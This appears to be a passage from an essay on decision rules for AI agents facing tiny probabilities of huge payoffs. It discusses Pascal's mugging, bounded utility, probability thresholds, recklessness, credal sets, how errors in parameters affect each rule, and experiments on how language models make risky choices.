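Tests at small stakes predict what an agent with a probability threshold will choose at large stakes, but only if the designers know which side of the threshold each probability falls on.

Tests that offer one sure option and one long shot can also mislead designers. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, notes that real choices rarely take this form. A voter slightly changes a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, and someone working to prevent human extinction slightly changes a risk that was neither zero nor one.

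An agent with a probability threshold of 10^-9 ignores a 10^-12 chance of 10^15 units. But suppose it already has an even chance of that prize and can give up 5 units to raise the chance by 10^-12. The probabilities before and after the increase are both far above the threshold, so the agent counts the difference in full, values it at 1,000 units and gives up the 5 units.

The bounded agent has a different weakness. Suppose it will receive 10^15 days unless a one-in-a-trillion accident leaves it with nothing. An agent that valued days equally would give up 1,000 days to remove the risk. With the utility function Bx/(B + x) and B = 10^6 days, the agent would give up about a trillion days, because losing them would barely reduce its utility when it has so many.

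Tarsney proves that no reasonable rule can refuse all such trades. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely states of the world, and an agent always prefers 5 more days for certain to a 10^-12 improvement in its chance of a much better outcome. A trader offers it 5 extra days in every state in exchange for 10^15 days in one of them. The agent accepts, and the trader repeats the offer with a different state each time. After a trillion trades, the agent has gained 5 × 10^12 days and lost 10^15 in every state, so it is certainly worse off. If it prefers more days to fewer, its preferences form a cycle.

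A designer who wants to avoid cyclic preferences must therefore accept that the agent will sometimes give up something of value for a tiny shift in probability, and needs to find out under what conditions it will do so.

### Distant galaxies and ancient history

A bounded agent's choices depend on how much value it thinks the world already contains. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid agent has some version of this problem if it cares about the total. Here is a case with a threshold of 10^-9. A distant galaxy, which the agent cannot affect, may contain a million happy people. The agent can create a million people here if state 2 occurs, or 10^18 people here if state 1 occurs:

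| Option | State 1 (0.9995 × 10^-9) | State 2 (10^-12) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10^6 | 0 | 0 |
| Create a million people in state 2 | 10^6 | 10^6 | 0 |
| Create 10^18 people in state 1 | 10^18 + 10^6 | 0 | 0 |

Creating 10^18 people is about a thousand times as likely to succeed as creating a million people in state 2, and would produce a trillion times as many lives. But the agent ignores the larger option because it leaves the total chance that anyone exists below the threshold. The agent prefers to create the million because doing so raises that chance to just over 10^-9. If the agent learned that the distant galaxy was empty, both options would fall below the threshold and a tie-break would favour the larger number of people.

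Uncertainty about remote events can affect an agent's choice even when the events themselves don't. Wilkinson considers an agent that cares about the total value of all history but doesn't know how good life was in ancient Egypt. Its uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than a normal distribution. If the curve is wide enough, a long shot can be more likely than a safe option to reach a given total, whatever that total is.

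The curve is wide enough for the example offer if there is an even chance that the past was more than 5 × 10^12 units better or worse than the agent's central estimate. Any agent that prefers an option with better chances at every level must then pay the mugger. That includes the agent with utility function Bx/(B + |x|), however low its ceiling, and an agent that ignores the tails of each gamble except to break ties.

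The tail-cutting agent behaves even more oddly, because it can pay when it is uncertain how good the past was, even though it would refuse if it knew, whatever the answer. In Wilkinson's example, the agent can predict that years of research into the ancient Indus Valley civilisation would lead it to refuse, but it cannot act on that conclusion until the research is done. To predict whether the agent will pay, its designers need to know what it believes about the past, including Bronze Age India.

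A designer could make the agent count only the difference it makes. That removes history from the calculation, but the agent will then sometimes choose an option that is less likely to reach any given level of total value. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes an agent that caps the utility of nearby and distant value separately, then adds the two. Distant events then can't affect a choice about what happens nearby. But no improvement in a distant galaxy, however large, can make up for a large enough loss nearby, and someone has to decide where "nearby" ends.

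### The case for recklessness

Wilkinson concludes from these problems that recklessness is the better choice and that the intuition against it deserves little weight. People handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

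Monton points out that people live only once. Wilkinson argues that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless agents, and if enough of those choices are reckless gambles, some will eventually succeed. This holds when the gambles are independent, like the missiles fired at the asteroid, but payments to the mugger all succeed or fail together.

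Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. They also argue that if an agent is unsure whether to be reckless and weighs the rival theories by their expected utility, the slightest confidence in a reckless theory makes it reckless. A designer who gives an AI some uncertainty about ethics, hoping to make it moderate, could therefore make it reckless instead.

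Russell finds that the principles behind the arguments for recklessness also count against it. One is separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Let W be a St. Petersburg lottery that creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. X and Y are lotteries with the same probabilities, but each of their outcomes creates one life fewer. W is better than either, so by separability, having W here and a copy of W far away is better than having X here and Y far away.

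An extra coin can link X and Y to W. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so the two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

If separability applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, the contradiction disappears and separability supports recklessness again. Restricting the principle behind the Indus Valley case has a similar effect. That principle is that an option is not better if there is some question to which no answer would make it better. It rules out recklessness if it applies to all questions, but helps to support recklessness if it applies only to questions with finitely many answers. Russell does not know which side is right and thinks every consistent view is very strange.

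A reckless agent that takes St. Petersburg lotteries seriously also lets distant events affect its choices, which weakens the case for making an agent reckless so that it is predictable.

### When the rule permits several acts

An agent that follows maximality can be unpredictable even to someone who knows its whole credal set, because the rule often permits several acts. The program must return one of them, so its choice depends on something outside the rule. If it returns the first permissible item on its list, an agent choosing among 100 projects may fund one only because a programmer entered it before the other permissible projects.

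Mogensen's comparison of malaria nets with wishes for sick children shows how wide these gaps can be. Mogensen cites figures from Bostrom which imply that the future could be worth about 10^40 lives. Suppose a donation saves one child from malaria. Any probability function in the set on which the donation also raises the risk of human extinction by more than 10^-40 then favours the wish.

Nobody can measure effects anywhere near that small, and the evidence on much larger effects conflicts. Some studies Mogensen cites find that when child mortality falls, parents have correspondingly fewer children, while others find a smaller response. More people might mean more inventions or more damage to the environment. Mogensen expects the same lack of evidence when comparing granting wishes with most other highly rated health charities, and argues that good evidence is also lacking for projects aimed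 directly at the distant future.

A bound on utility would narrow the gap. If the agent's utility starts near zero and is capped at the value of a million lives, the wish would have the higher expected utility only under probability functions that put the added risk of extinction at about one in a million or higher.

Designers cannot tell from tests on pairs of options what the agent will do with a longer list. Suppose one function in the set values options X, Y and Z at 1, 0 and 2, and the other values them at 0, 3 and 1. Offered X and Y, the agent may take either. If Z is added, the agent may still take Y but not X, because Z is better than X under both functions.

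Tarsney suggests that an agent could fill such gaps as it goes along, by treating each choice as a preference that binds it later. In the trillion trades above, it could keep taking the sure 5 days until one more trade would leave it worse off than at the start, and then stop. This avoids the sure loss, but two agents that start out identical can develop different preferences if they meet the same offers in a different order. Designers would therefore need each agent's full history to predict its next choice.

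### How exact must the settings be?

Every defence has settings that the designer must choose, and some forgive mistakes better than others:

| Setting | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | B ten times too high | gives up 10^-5 instead of 10^-6 of a day for the example offer; takes one more of the devil's deals |
| Shape of the bounded function | utility approaches the ceiling more slowly | can take 31 of the devil's deals instead of 9 |
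| Threshold | ten times too low | takes about 2,300 more of the devil's deals |
| Grouping of outcomes | merges two outcomes near 10^15 units, each with probability 0.6 × 10^-9 | values them at 1.2 million units instead of zero |
| Penalty constant | k = 6 instead of 4 | pays 5 units for a promise of any size instead of none |
| Penalty rate | 1/V^0.99 instead of 1/V | pays 5 units for any promise above about 10^70 |
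| Credal set | omits the only function that gives the promise a probability of 0, and the next lowest gives it 10^-14 | a Gamma-maximin agent pays instead of refusing |

(The slower function in the second row is B × L/(1 + L), where L is the base-10 logarithm of 1 + x. The agent ends with a 96.9% chance of 10^31 years.)

Errors matter least in setting a utility bound. If the agent starts from zero, a tenfold error changes what a mugger can extract by about a factor of ten. Errors matter most in setting the rate of a leverage penalty. If the exponent is 1% too low, the error hardly matters for ordinary promises, but the mugger can raise the promise until the error determines what the agent does. If the exponent is 1% too high, so that the penalty is 1/V^1.01, the agent becomes more like Yudkowsky's Muggle as the promise grows. It needs evidence of only about 7 to 1 for a promise of 10^15 units,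 but for a googolplex it needs more than any person could ever receive.

A designer can at least narrow down the threshold. As Lewis observes, an agent with a threshold above one in a million would ignore risks that people routinely guard against. An agent with a threshold of 10^-12 or lower would pay the mugger in the example offer. That leaves a millionfold range, so the last deal the agent accepts from the devil could be anywhere from about number 13,800 to about number 27,600.

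There is no agreed method for choosing which probability functions belong in an agent's credal set. Mogensen discusses a proposal by White that the agent's probabilities should cover every objective chance that its evidence leaves open. Joyce's counterexample is a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. The coin could have almost any bias, yet the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. Joyce does not offer a precise rule to replace White's. Since Gamma-maximin depends entirely on the most extreme functions in the set, the designer's choice of rule can change whether the agent pays the mugger.

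### What language models do

Designers can't look up a bound or threshold in a language model, so they have to rely on tests to predict what it will do. In the St. Petersburg experiment by Huang and colleagues, two of the 28 models typically bid an infinite amount for the open-ended game. When the researchers offered 100 plays with a $100 cap, about half the models bid the cap. Telling a model that it had $10,000 instead of $100 often had a weak or inconsistent effect. Training models to follow instructions often lowered their bids but left most of these patterns unchanged.

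A designer who knows only that an agent maximises expected value cannot predict how it will choose between options of equal expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5-nano almost always chose the option with the higher expected value when there was one. When a gamble and a sure amount had equal expected value, it took the gamble between 0% and 44% of the time, depending on the experimental set-up.

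The size of the payoffs also affects what agents do. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change the strategic problem, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt told them to be selfish than if it told them to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative.

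None of these experiments asked a model to pay a stranger in exchange for an implausible promise, but they give reason to doubt that a model's choices about a few dollars would predict its response to an offer of 10^15 units of any good.
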